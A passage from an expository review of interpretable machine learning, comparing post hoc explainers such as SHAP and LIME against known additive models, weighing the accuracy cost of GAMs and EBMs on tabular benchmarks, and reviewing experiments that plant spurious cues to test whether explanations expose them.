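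| Boston house prices, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices, neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO home-equity loans, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO home-equity loans, neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.001 |

SHAP's near-perfect scores agree with Bordt and von Luxburg's proof that interventional SHAP recovers an additive model. The poor scores for partial dependence are more surprising. If a model has no interactions, its partial dependence curves can differ from the true curves only by a constant, as long as both use the scale on which the terms add. Part of the error may therefore come from constants or from the choice of scale. LIME's errors are easier to understand. LIME estimates slopes, and the test multiplies each slope by the feature's value to get a contribution,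 which can be far from the height of a curved shape function. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that LIME's explanation of a sum of functions is the sum of its explanations of each function, so researchers can study these errors one curve at a time when the model is additive.

One feature in the Boston data is derived from the proportion of Black residents in each town, and the neural network used it to predict house prices. SHAP traced the effect closely. LIME recovered only its average level, and MAPLE, another method based on local linear models, missed it. An auditor who used only LIME or MAPLE could have overlooked the model's reliance on race.

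### Which quantity counts as the true contribution

SHAP did well in these tests partly because the truth was defined as the height of each term. In a newer benchmark, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) use a different definition. For tabular data, they trained a neural network on three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The true importance of a feature is the change in the network's output when that feature drops by one step. They scored each explainer by how much its importances overlapped with the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. The plain gradient scored 0.98, KernelSHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

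The change over one small step is almost the definition of a gradient, so the gradient could hardly lose. The formula behind the training labels shows how far the two definitions can diverge. A case is positive if

0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

When all three features equal 1, x₁ contributes 0.5 to a total of 0.875, more than the other two combined. But lowering x₁ to 0.99 changes the total by less than 0.0001, because the sine curve is flat at its peak. x₁ is therefore the most important feature when importance is measured by contribution, but it barely matters when importance is measured by slope.

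*XAI-Units* (2025), a set of small test models with known attributions, instead defines the true attributions relative to a baseline input, because most attribution methods do the same. This is reasonable for checking whether software computes what it is supposed to. But a benchmark that adopts the definition used by one family of methods will tend to favour that family, and its top-scoring method is the best only for people who want attributions defined that way.

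The ranking of explainers also depends on how they are scored. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also tested explainers on silhouettes of artificial birds, where the true importance of a wing or a beak is the change in the output when that part disappears. No method scored above 0.38 for overlap, and the gradient-based methods scored slightly higher than the others. On a second measure, of whether the important regions outrank random ones, LIME scored 0.93 and the plain gradient 0.50, which is no better than chance.

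### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Most black boxes have no readable terms to check an explanation against, but the explanation can be turned into a model and tested on how well it predicts the black box's outputs. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) did this for neural networks on five datasets in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*. For each feature, they averaged SHAP values into one curve and gradients into another. They compared these curves, and partial dependence curves, with additive models trained to imitate the network. The trained models matched the network best on all five datasets, which is unsurprising because only they had been fitted to its outputs. Neither SHAP nor partial dependence was consistently better than the other.

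Selbæk and Hammer rebuild the predictor without fitting, by adding the value from each feature's curve to the black box's average output. If the average is 0.20 and a patient's age and blood pressure have curve values of +0.05 and +0.03, the rebuilt predictor returns 0.28. Partial dependence and ALE (accumulated local effects) supply such curves directly. ALE adds up the model's changes over narrow ranges of a feature, which avoids unrealistic combinations of feature values. SHAP and LIME explain single cases, so Selbæk and Hammer sort the cases by the feature's value, divide them into up to 20 groups and average the attributions in each. For LIME, they first convert the slopes into contributions.

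The score is R², the share of the variance in the black box's outputs that the rebuilt predictor reproduces on held-out cases. An R² of 0 means the predictor does no better than always guessing the average, and a negative R² means it does worse. The experiments cover 13 real datasets, nine synthetic ones and four types of black box (random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines).

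Two controls test whether the score depends on the explanation. In one, the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values. Average R² on the real data fell from 0.798 to −0.416 for SHAP and from 0.702 to −0.654 for partial dependence. In the other, they applied the grouping and averaging to the black box's own predictions, without using any explanation. With the weight of each curve refitted, this control reached 0.781, compared with 0.805 for partial dependence, 0.806 for ALE and 0.823 for SHAP. The explanations scored only slightly higher, so most of the score can be obtained without any attribution method.

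The best method depended on the data. On the five synthetic datasets with independent features, partial dependence beat SHAP every time, though only by 0.005 on average. This fits the theorem that partial dependence gives the best additive summary when features are independent. On the 13 real datasets, where features are correlated, SHAP beat partial dependence 12 times, by 0.096 on average. ALE and partial dependence were too close to rank, and LIME came last.

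Selbæk and Hammer plausibly attribute the reversal to dependence between features, but the real datasets also differ from the synthetic ones in other ways. Most of SHAP's lead also seems to come from scale, since refitting the weights shrinks it from 0.096 to 0.018. Selbæk and Hammer also left out one dataset, of telescope measurements, because partial dependence failed so badly for one model that the result dominated the averages. Tan and colleagues had used a dataset of the same name, on which partial dependence was also much less faithful than SHAP.

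A good rebuilt predictor does not guarantee correct attributions. With duplicated columns, for example, the rebuilt predictions are the same whichever column gets the curve. Carmichael and Scheirer found something similar when they ranked explainers by how well their contributions added up to the model's output and by how correct the individual contributions were. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 across models, with only four or five explainers in each comparison.

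Checking only the totals of an explanation's shares can be especially misleading. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, call an explainer consistent if cases with the same explanation always get the same prediction. SHAP is perfectly consistent because its shares add up to the prediction minus a constant, but invented shares with the right total would be too. Selbæk and Hammer warn against a related shortcut, predicting a new case by averaging the SHAP totals of nearby cases. The individual shares cancel out of the calculation, so invented shares with the same totals would give the same result.

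### Quality scores that reward a damaged explanation

Researchers often rate explanations with general quality metrics that don't require knowing the correct explanation. Selbæk and Hammer tested five of these, along with their own R². They added increasing amounts of noise to the explanations' curves or shuffled them, then counted how often each metric rated the intact version higher than the damaged one. Random ratings would favor the intact version half the time.

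| Metric | Prefers intact to slightly noisy curves | Prefers intact to shuffled curves | Average over all four kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| R² of the rebuilt predictor | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 35% | 74% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 29% | 35% |
| Complexity | 34% | 28% | 32% |

The complexity and sparseness metrics failed at every level of damage. Both reward explanations that concentrate on a few features, and noise tends to inflate some features by chance. Neither metric was designed to measure faithfulness, and a better score is not a sign of a more accurate explanation, though a short explanation may still be easier to read. Infidelity, which is meant to measure accuracy, handled noise but usually gave better scores to the shuffled curves. It checks whether attributions predict the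 effect of small changes to the input, and Selbæk and Hammer think it depends mainly on the size of the attributions, which shuffling preserves. Their own measure was statistically tied with faithfulness correlation, an older metric that hides random groups of features and checks whether the output changes as the attributions predict.

### The case for keeping the black box

Selbæk and Hammer think their results count somewhat against Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model for high-stakes decisions. On the eight classification datasets, the average AUROC was 0.917 for the black boxes, 0.900 for a GAM fitted directly to the outcomes, and 0.895 for the predictor rebuilt from SHAP curves. A black box therefore ranked a random positive case below a random negative one 8.3% of the time, compared with 10% for the GAM. Someone who keeps the black box and studies its SHAP curves gets this extra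 accuracy, and the curves carry nearly as much information about the outcome as the GAM.

This is a serious argument, because a hospital that wants accurate predictions and a general picture of how each feature relates to risk would lose little by using a black box with post hoc explanations. The hospital could also measure that loss on its own data. The argument also weakens the claim that an approximate explanation must be a poor one.

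However, 0.895 measures how well the curves predict the outcome, and an overseer also has to know what the black box does. SHAP's curves had an R² of 0.798 against the black boxes' own outputs, so they missed about a fifth of the variance. The GAM's curves reproduce its outputs exactly because they are the model. The GAM here had no interaction terms, so the experiment cannot show how much of the accuracy gap an EBM would close.

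Selbæk and Hammer add that correlation between features, at levels typical of real data, lowers the explanations' R² by only 1–2%. That estimate comes from synthetic data with a correlation of 0.3. On their real datasets, refitting the weights raised the R² of partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, or about 15%, so the loss there looks considerably larger. They accept that their measure does not settle the dispute with Rudin, which also depends on whether people can audit a system and contest its decisions.

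### Accuracy about the model and usefulness to a person

Tests against a known model can show that an explainer misrepresents what the model computes, and by how much. They are better at ruling explainers out than at approving them. Carmichael and Scheirer note that a good result on their models does not prove that an explainer is faithful to every model, and ordinary neural networks have more interactions than the models they tested. They recommend such tests as an inexpensive filter before any study with users. The result can also depend on where people use the system. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials. Such explanations may be acceptable in North America but not in Australia.

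These tests don't measure whether an explanation helps anyone. An additive scorer gets a perfect mark by definition, however many terms it has. Selbæk and Hammer describe their method as an automated version of experiments in which people use an explanation to predict a model's output, with a fixed formula in place of the person. One of their datasets, on spam email, has 57 features. The formula can add up all 57 curve values, but a loan officer with two minutes for each application might not manage ten.

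## How much accuracy an additive model gives up

People usually accept a black box because they expect it to predict better. How much better depends mostly on the data. On some problems an additive model is almost as accurate, and on others a black box's errors are a third smaller.

### A screening problem where the model hardly matters

Besides testing explainers, Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared the accuracy of their ten heart-attack models. Of the survey's respondents, 25,108 (5.7%) reported a heart attack. The researchers trained on 60% of the data, tuned on 20% and tested on the remaining 20%, repeating this for five random splits. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The table shows six of the models.

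| Model | All 39 features | 37 features | 15 self-reported features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| Logistic regression with spline curves | 0.8912 | 0.8407 | 0.8208 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 | 0.8223 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

CatBoost, like XGBoost, is an ensemble of boosted trees. TabICL is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on many other tables. It takes the training cases as part of its input and predicts new cases without further fitting.

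The 37-feature version leaves out whether the person has had a chest CT scan or an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease. Both are signs that doctors have already found or suspected heart disease. Using them is target leakage, because a leaking predictor is a consequence of the outcome or is recorded after it. Without them, every model's AUROC fell by about 0.05, meaning each model put about 50 more of every 1,000 pairs in the wrong order. The EBM and TabICL differ by one pair in 1,000. Published models for this survey often report an AUROC near 0.89, but a plain logistic regression also reaches that level with the two leaking features.

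Before running the comparison, Bin Tareaf and colleagues decided to call the EBM non-inferior to another model if the data ruled out its being worse by 0.005 or more. This standard is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can happen just because a study is small. The EBM met the standard against all nine alternatives on every set of features.

However, all ten models score within 0.0045 of one another on the 37 features, a spread smaller than the test's margin. Logistic regression is only 0.0035 behind TabICL, the best model. Passing the test therefore does not show that the EBM's curves and interaction terms are worth having. The scores themselves are more informative, with the EBM 0.0010 behind TabICL and 0.0025 ahead of logistic regression.

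The researchers then applied the models to 430,755 respondents from the following year, with 34 features and the same decision thresholds. The EBM and CatBoost both found about 86% of the people who had had a heart attack. Among every 1,000 people who had not, the EBM wrongly flagged 344 and CatBoost 339. A health service might care about five extra false alarms per 1,000, but it would have to weigh them against the 339 it would get anyway. Computing time differed much more than accuracy. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor.

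### Comparisons across many datasets

Results from one survey may not hold on other data. In an early comparison, *GAM(e) changer or not?*, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) tested five kinds of GAM against six standard models, mostly at default settings, on 12 datasets of 205 to 103,904 cases. They concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

On the seven classification datasets, the best black box led the best GAM by at most 0.012 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. The gap was this large on two datasets. On one of them, which concerned airline customers, the best GAM was ExNN. Each of its curves takes a blend of all the features as input, so a reader cannot look up the effect of any single feature. The gap there was larger under the stricter definition of an additive scorer, which excludes ExNN.

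Results varied more on the five regression datasets, where the model predicts a quantity. The EBM was the best model on two of them. On the Bike dataset, its typical error was 0.060 and XGBoost's was 0.041, which is 32% lower.

Selbæk and Hammer found an AUROC of 0.917 for black boxes and 0.900 for a spline GAM across eight classification datasets, which had between 270 and 5,404 cases and included medical records, wine quality, spam emails and speech sounds. They chose datasets with many continuous features and tuned the black boxes by random search. Their GAM had no interaction terms, which made it a weaker additive model than an EBM. On the other hand, 0.917 is the average of four kinds of black box, so picking the best one for each dataset would have given a score at least as high. A linear model reached 0.883, so allowing curves closed half the gap between the linear model and the black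 boxes.

Comparisons on only a few datasets can easily make the gap seem closed. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reproduces results for three datasets from the EBM software's documentation. The EBM scored 0.928 on income data and XGBoost 0.927. Both scored 0.981 on card fraud, and on heart disease the EBM scored 0.898 and XGBoost 0.851. Liyanage and Thayasivam also tuned the EBM themselves, which changed its AUROC by less than 0.002 on each dataset.

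A much larger benchmark, *TabArena*, is less favourable to the EBM. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51. They required real prediction tasks with 500 to 250,000 training cases, and rejected duplicates, artificial data and datasets with irreparable leakage. For most models that can be tuned, they tried the default settings and 200 random configurations. They agreed the EBM's range of settings with its developers. In the first results, some version of the EBM came first on two of the 51 datasets.

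The benchmark's public leaderboard keeps growing, and *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a new foundation model, lists 99 entries. The table shows some of them in their tuned versions, except for Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model that runs without tuning. Elo rates models by which one does better on each dataset, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 91%. The last two columns show the gap between a model's error and the lowest error of any entry on the same dataset, as a percentage of the model's own error. For example, if the model's error is 0.10 and the lowest is 0.08, the gap is 20%.

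| Model | Elo, 38 classification datasets | Elo, 13 regression datasets | Average distance from best, classification | Average distance from best, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,920 | 2,395 | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| CatBoost | 1,391 | 1,497 | 19.2% | 10.3% |
| XGBoost | 1,340 | 1,422 | 20.5% | 11.3% |
| EBM | 1,268 | 1,105 | 22.7% | 16.9% |
| Random forest | 1,151 | 1,130 | 25.7% | 16.4% |

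These ratings imply that CatBoost beats the EBM on about two in three classification datasets and about nine in ten regression datasets, although the 13 regression datasets are too few for a precise estimate. Kumo-Tabular would beat the EBM on about 98% of classification datasets.

Elo ratings depend on how often a model wins, not on the margin, so a model that always lost by 0.001 would get a very low rating. The distances are a better guide to how much accuracy an overseer would give up. Suppose the best model for a yes-or-no problem has an AUROC of 0.920, and the other models are at their average classification distances from it. The foundation model Kumo-Tabular would then reach 0.915, the boosted-tree model CatBoost 0.901, and the EBM 0.896. Switching to the EBM would lower AUROC by about 0.005 for an overseer using CatBoost and by about 0.019 for one using Kumo-Tabular.

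How much accuracy an organisation would lose therefore depends on the model it uses now. A tuned EBM has a higher classification rating than either a random forest or XGBoost at its default settings (1,225), which means many organisations could expect to gain accuracy by switching to one for classification. The loss is largest for those that would otherwise use the newest foundation models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested only two foundation models, TabICL and an early version of TabPFN, and newer models have since overtaken both. Their audit does not show that an EBM can match the current leaders, though on that survey even moving from logistic regression to TabICL gained very little.

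Two details of the benchmark affect how to interpret the EBM's rating. Erickson and colleagues did not enforce their one-hour training limit for EBMs, which helped their rating slightly. They also averaged eight copies of each tunable model, trained on different parts of the data. Averaging the scores of eight additive models gives another additive model, but averaging their probabilities gives a model whose log-odds are not an exact sum.

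### Noise, interactions and features that mean nothing alone

Noise is a plausible explanation for the difference between classification and regression in these results. Suppose the predictable variance in an outcome is 1, and interactions account for 10% of it. We can then compare an additive model that captures everything except the interactions with a perfect model that captures those too.

- If the outcome also has a random variance of 4, the mean squared error is 4.1 for the additive model and 4.0 for the perfect one. The additive model's typical error (the square root) is 1.2% larger.
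- If the random variance is only 0.05, the mean squared errors are 0.15 and 0.05, and the additive model's typical error is 73% larger.

The additive model misses the same interactions in both cases, but in the first case noise hides almost all of the loss. Many of the benchmark's classification datasets concern what people do or what happens to them, such as defaulting on a loan, leaving a bank or returning to hospital, and no model can predict these well from a few columns. Several of the regression datasets concern physical quantities, such as the strength of concrete, the sound an aerofoil makes or the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. These probably have less randomness and more interactions. Neither report measures the noise in each dataset, so this explanation is untested.

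How the features are defined also matters. If the risk of default depends on debt divided by income, separate curves for debt and income cannot represent it exactly, but a single curve can if an analyst adds the ratio as a column. Erickson and colleagues ran every model without this kind of feature engineering and note that it could change the ranking. Such features would probably help additive models more than boosted trees, which can approximate a ratio without them.

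An additive model fails completely when features are informative only in combination. Take three independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the outcome be 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing two of the features doesn't help predict the outcome, because the third decides it. Every curve and every pairwise term is therefore flat, and an EBM with pairwise terms has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. A decision tree that checks all three features reaches 1.0.

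Few tables behave like this, but images do to a large extent. The brightness of one pixel is almost no help in telling whether a picture contains a dog, because the dog may be anywhere and of any colour. Text is less extreme, since single words carry some meaning, but "not" can reverse the meaning of a word several places later. Erickson and colleagues left out datasets derived from images, text and sound, including at least 16 on handwritten digits or letters. Their results therefore describe the kind of data on which additive models are most likely to do well, and do not cover search ranking. For images and text, a neural network has to learn suitable features before an additive score can combine them.

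### Why noisy problems have many good models

Semenova, Rudin and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect simple models to do well on noisy problems. They use the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a small tolerance of the lowest possible. When outcomes are noisy, a flexible model fits more of the noise in its training data and does worse on new cases. An analyst who checks models on held-out data will therefore tend to choose a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models falls within the tolerance. If a large share of the models is nearly optimal, some of them probably also have a property the analyst wants, such as being short or additive.

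The screening audit fits this argument well. Ten models of very different kinds came within 0.0045 of one another on a noisy outcome, and the simplest was close to the best. The heart disease results that Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce also fit, since XGBoost scored 0.851, well below logistic regression (0.895) and the EBM (0.898). This was the smallest of their three datasets, and flexible models overfit most easily on small datasets.

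The larger benchmark only partly supports this argument. An EBM is usually close to boosted trees in classification, but it is on average 22.7% away from the lowest error, and if the argument held, we would expect a smaller gap on noisy data. Foundation models may be the reason. The argument depends on flexible models overfitting, but a foundation model has already learned from other tables which patterns are likely. Erickson and colleagues found such models strongest on small datasets, where simple models used to have an advantage because flexible ones overfit.

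Even where the argument holds, a good additive model is likely but not guaranteed, so someone still has to train one and compare it with the alternatives on held-out data. This takes little work for most tabular datasets, and it would be required under Rudin's proposed rule against using black boxes when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

Models with equal accuracy can also give the same person different predictions. On the screening survey, the EBM's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with those of the tree-based models but only 0.83 with those of the foundation models, despite nearly identical AUROCs. Part of this difference may arise because the researchers weighted rare cases when training the EBM, which inflated its probabilities. The rest would mean that the models identify different people as at risk, and comparing averages cannot show who would gain or lose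 from a switch.

### How many terms a person can read

Interaction terms recover some of the lost accuracy but make the model longer. With 37 features there are 666 possible pairs, so an EBM includes only a few of them. Liyanage and Thayasivam tuned the number of pairs between 0 and 10. A model with 37 features and 10 interaction terms has 37 curves and 10 heat maps, so checking all of it means looking at 47 plots.

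The terms are also harder to use one at a time. To find out how sex affects a score in the screening EBM, a reader has to add the values from at least four plots, one for sex alone and one each for its interactions with age, general health and smoking.

How many terms a model can have and still be readable depends on the task. A patient who wants to contest one score could sort 47 contributions by size and check the largest few. An auditor who wants to be sure that no curve is faulty has to inspect all 47. A doctor who wants to predict the score without a computer needs a model closer in length to CHADS₂, which has five items.

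The datasets in TabArena indicate roughly how often length is a problem. Of the 51, 27 have at most 20 columns, and an EBM for one of these would fit on a few pages. Another 12 have between 21 and 50 columns. The remaining 12 have more than 50, and three of those have over 1,000. An EBM for any of these three would still be an exact sum, but it would have too many curves for anyone to review carefully.

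Dropping features to shorten a model can reduce accuracy more than additivity does. In the screening audit, going from 37 features to 15 lowered the EBM's AUROC from 0.8430 to 0.8225. That loss of 0.0205 is about 20 times the difference between the EBM and TabICL. It probably overstates the accuracy lost by shortening a model, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed every feature that depended on contact with a doctor, however useful it was. Keeping the 15 most predictive features would have reduced accuracy less. But an organisation that insists on a one-page model can still expect most of the loss to come from the page limit.

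A short model can also be unreadable. When Zschech and colleagues trained neural additive models without extensive tuning, the networks overfitted and produced curves too jagged for the researchers to interpret. An EBM can match XGBoost's accuracy on the card fraud data, but most of the features are anonymised, so readers cannot tell what most of its exact curves describe.

*Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of choosing features. The researchers asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one on customers leaving a telephone company and one on physical signs of smoking. They took the ten most predictive features and kept the five that people understood best. They report that accuracy stayed high, but they have not yet tested whether the resulting explanations help users. The participants were volunteers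 from the general public, and a cardiologist would presumably rate a list of blood tests quite differently than they would.

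## Experiments with planted false signals

If a hospital's tag appears on most of its X-rays of sick patients, a model can rely on the tag, score well on that hospital's test data and then fail at another hospital. Researchers test whether explanations would expose such a fault by planting a false cue in the training data, confirming that the model depends on it, and checking whether the explanations reveal it to someone who does not know the cue. Someone who already suspects the tag can check more easily, by covering it and seeing whether the prediction changes.

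### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran this experiment on image classifiers in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). Their networks estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, and told ten breeds of dog apart. The planted cue was a small hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background, and it always appeared with the same class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on images of children who had not reached puberty.

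Adebayo and colleagues measured each network's dependence on a cue with a spurious score. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network assigned to other classes, added the cue, and calculated the fraction that switched to the cue's class. If 90 of 100 hand X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when a tag is added, the score is 0.9. They called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. The experiment therefore leaves out networks that depend on a cue only partly, which are probably harder to detect.

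They then compared heat maps using a visual similarity score, where 1 means identical. They treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

- Detection compares the spurious network's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern compares the spurious and normal networks' maps of images without the cue. A high value is bad, because someone looking at ordinary images would see nothing unusual.
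- False alarm compares the two networks' maps of images with the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal network would look as suspicious as the spurious one.

The table gives the results for bone age. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and Guided Backprop discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network.

| Method | Tag: detection | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: detection | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
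|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image but mostly missed the blur. The maps of normal networks also marked the tag. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the network that relied on the tag (0.71). A bright patch over the tag was therefore poor evidence that the network used it.

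The cause-for-concern results are less clear. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning when the cue is absent, but for three of the four methods the two networks' maps were only weakly similar. An overseer without a normal network for comparison could not use this difference. It might also be no larger than the difference between two normal networks from separate training runs, but the results do not include that comparison.

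The figures for blur also need some caution. The paper's appendix has another set of results for what appears to be the same detection measure, with values for blur from 0.49 to 0.92. The two sets roughly agree for the tag, but the paper does not explain why they differ for blur.

Two other kinds of explanation had similar limits. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. When users tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected them with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it missed the blur. If users tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, the spurious and normal networks looked alike. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. They ranked tagged training images highly if the user started from a tagged test image, so the user again had to know what to look for.

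### Participants who had to judge the network

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
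|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the spurious network. Without a warning, explanations lowered its rating from 4 to 3. But a rating of 3 meant participants were undecided, and those with influence functions also gave the normal network a 3. A hospital that relied on people like these would probably have used the faulty network.

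The study did not include an additive model, so it shows a weakness of post hoc methods on images without showing that an additive scorer would have done better.

### Attribution methods since 2022

Newer experiments confirm that a heat map cannot show a cue that is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows and planted a patch that identified the sheep. The network then mistook many sheep without a patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal why, because the patch was not in those images. The paper proposes tracing the error back to the training images, where the patch is visible.

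Other methods look for patterns across a whole dataset. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and uses permutation tests to compare the rankings of different models. An older method, SpRAy, groups similar heat maps, so a corner tag can show up as a cluster even if nobody suspected it. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy with little data and very strong false cues. It performed poorly when the features were complex or few images broke the pattern.

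Explanations were more useful for correcting the networks. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, correction methods that use explanations generally did better than those that do not. The most consistent one, counterfactual knowledge distillation, generates versions of images changed just enough to alter the network's decision and adds them to the training data. However, most of the methods needed labels showing which images contained the cue, and the validation data had too few exceptions to choose the methods' settings reliably.

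LIME and SHAP attributions can be wrong because both methods hide parts of the input, which produces images unlike any in the network's training data. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a brain scan that a network correctly labels "tumour". Masking irrelevant areas changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Fitting a small linear correction to the network's outputs improved both LIME and SHAP on such scans, but the explanations then describe the corrected network, not the original. A developer can exploit the same weakness to build a model whose attributions misrepresent what it uses.

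In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) studied a problem that better masking would not solve. They added a red marker to all the dog images in a training set and to some of the cat images. Suppose the marker raises the "cat" score by 2 when the rest of the image is hidden, lowers it by 1 when the whole cat is visible, and has an effect that declines evenly in between. The Shapley value gives every stage equal weight, so it credits the marker with +0.5, and an overseer would mistake the marker for supporting evidence even though removing it from the full image would raise the cat score. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the least core, another rule from game theory, often gives such distractions less credit.

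For text, *UNMASK* (2026) starts with the classifier's behaviour instead of a heat map. Suppose reviews that mention "Spielberg" are usually positive. The method checks whether the classifier calls negative reviews positive more often when they mention him than when they don't. Cues that pass this statistical test go on to a second check with edited texts. The method needs a list of candidate cues, but it can test many of them without anyone interpreting a heat map.

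### Planted cues in an additive scorer

If the false cue is a column in a table, an additive scorer does well on the same kind of test. Suppose 10% of patients have a hospital tag and the tag raises the log-odds by 2.0. After centring, the tag contributes +1.8 for patients who have it and −0.2 for everyone else. Anyone who opens the tag's plot sees this jump, even if no current patient has a tag. If the model does not use the tag, the plot is flat, so there is no false alarm.

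The bar chart for an untagged patient is much less helpful on its own, because a contribution of −0.2 looks harmless. If the table has no column for the tag, the model may pick up the same information through other columns, whose curves look reasonable.

The curves also depend on the training algorithm. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained several kinds of GAM on data about 6,172 COMPAS defendants. The main models had AUROCs between 0.742 and 0.745, but race had a strong effect in a spline GAM, a clear effect in a standard EBM and almost none in a variant of the EBM. At each step, the variant updates whichever feature reduces the error most instead of cycling through them all, so a weaker feature that overlaps with stronger ones gets little weight.

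The variant hardly uses race directly, but it may use other features that carry the same information. An auditor who took its flat curve for race to mean that the data contain no racial bias could be badly wrong. Chang and colleagues therefore prefer models that spread weight over many features for finding bias.

The variant was also less accurate for some small groups. Its error, measured as cross-entropy loss, was 0.5% higher than the standard EBM's overall but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. However, there were only 31 Asian defendants, and the error was 2.3% lower for the 11 Native American defendants. Census data on income give somewhat better evidence. There the variant's error was 5.3% higher overall and 19.1% higher for the 271 people in the racial category "Other".

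### How well GAMs recover known curves

Chang and colleagues tested which algorithms find the true pattern by taking the features of six real datasets and generating new outcomes from GAMs with known curves. They used five kinds of GAM as generators, some smooth and some jumpy, and measured how far each algorithm's curves were from the true ones. On each generated dataset, the best algorithm scored 100 and the worst 0. The table gives each algorithm's lowest score across the five generators, averaged over the six datasets.

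| Algorithm | Worst-case score |
|---|---|
| FLAM, which penalises changes between neighbouring values | 53.8 |
| XGBoost with single-split trees | 52.2 |
| EBM | 38.1 |
| Spline GAM | 35.1 |
| EBM variant that favours the strongest feature | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | 20.3 |

These scores compare the algorithms with one another, so they do not show how large the errors were. No algorithm was good in every case, and each tended to do best on data from its own kind of model. Splines smoothed over real jumps. In actual intensive-care records, filling in missing values with the average had created a sudden drop in risk, which the EBM showed clearly and the splines blurred.

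The tree-based models made the opposite mistake. In one simulation the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, but the EBM and XGBoost both produced a sudden jump at 225. The plots are faithful to the models, but the jump is a false alarm because a doctor who looked for its medical cause would not find one.

Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs overall, partly because they are good at showing abrupt anomalies. Co-author Rich Caruana helped develop the EBM, although two other algorithms did better than it on this test. It seems sensible for an overseer to train at least two kinds of GAM and investigate any feature on which they disagree.

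### The same fault in exact curves and SHAP plots

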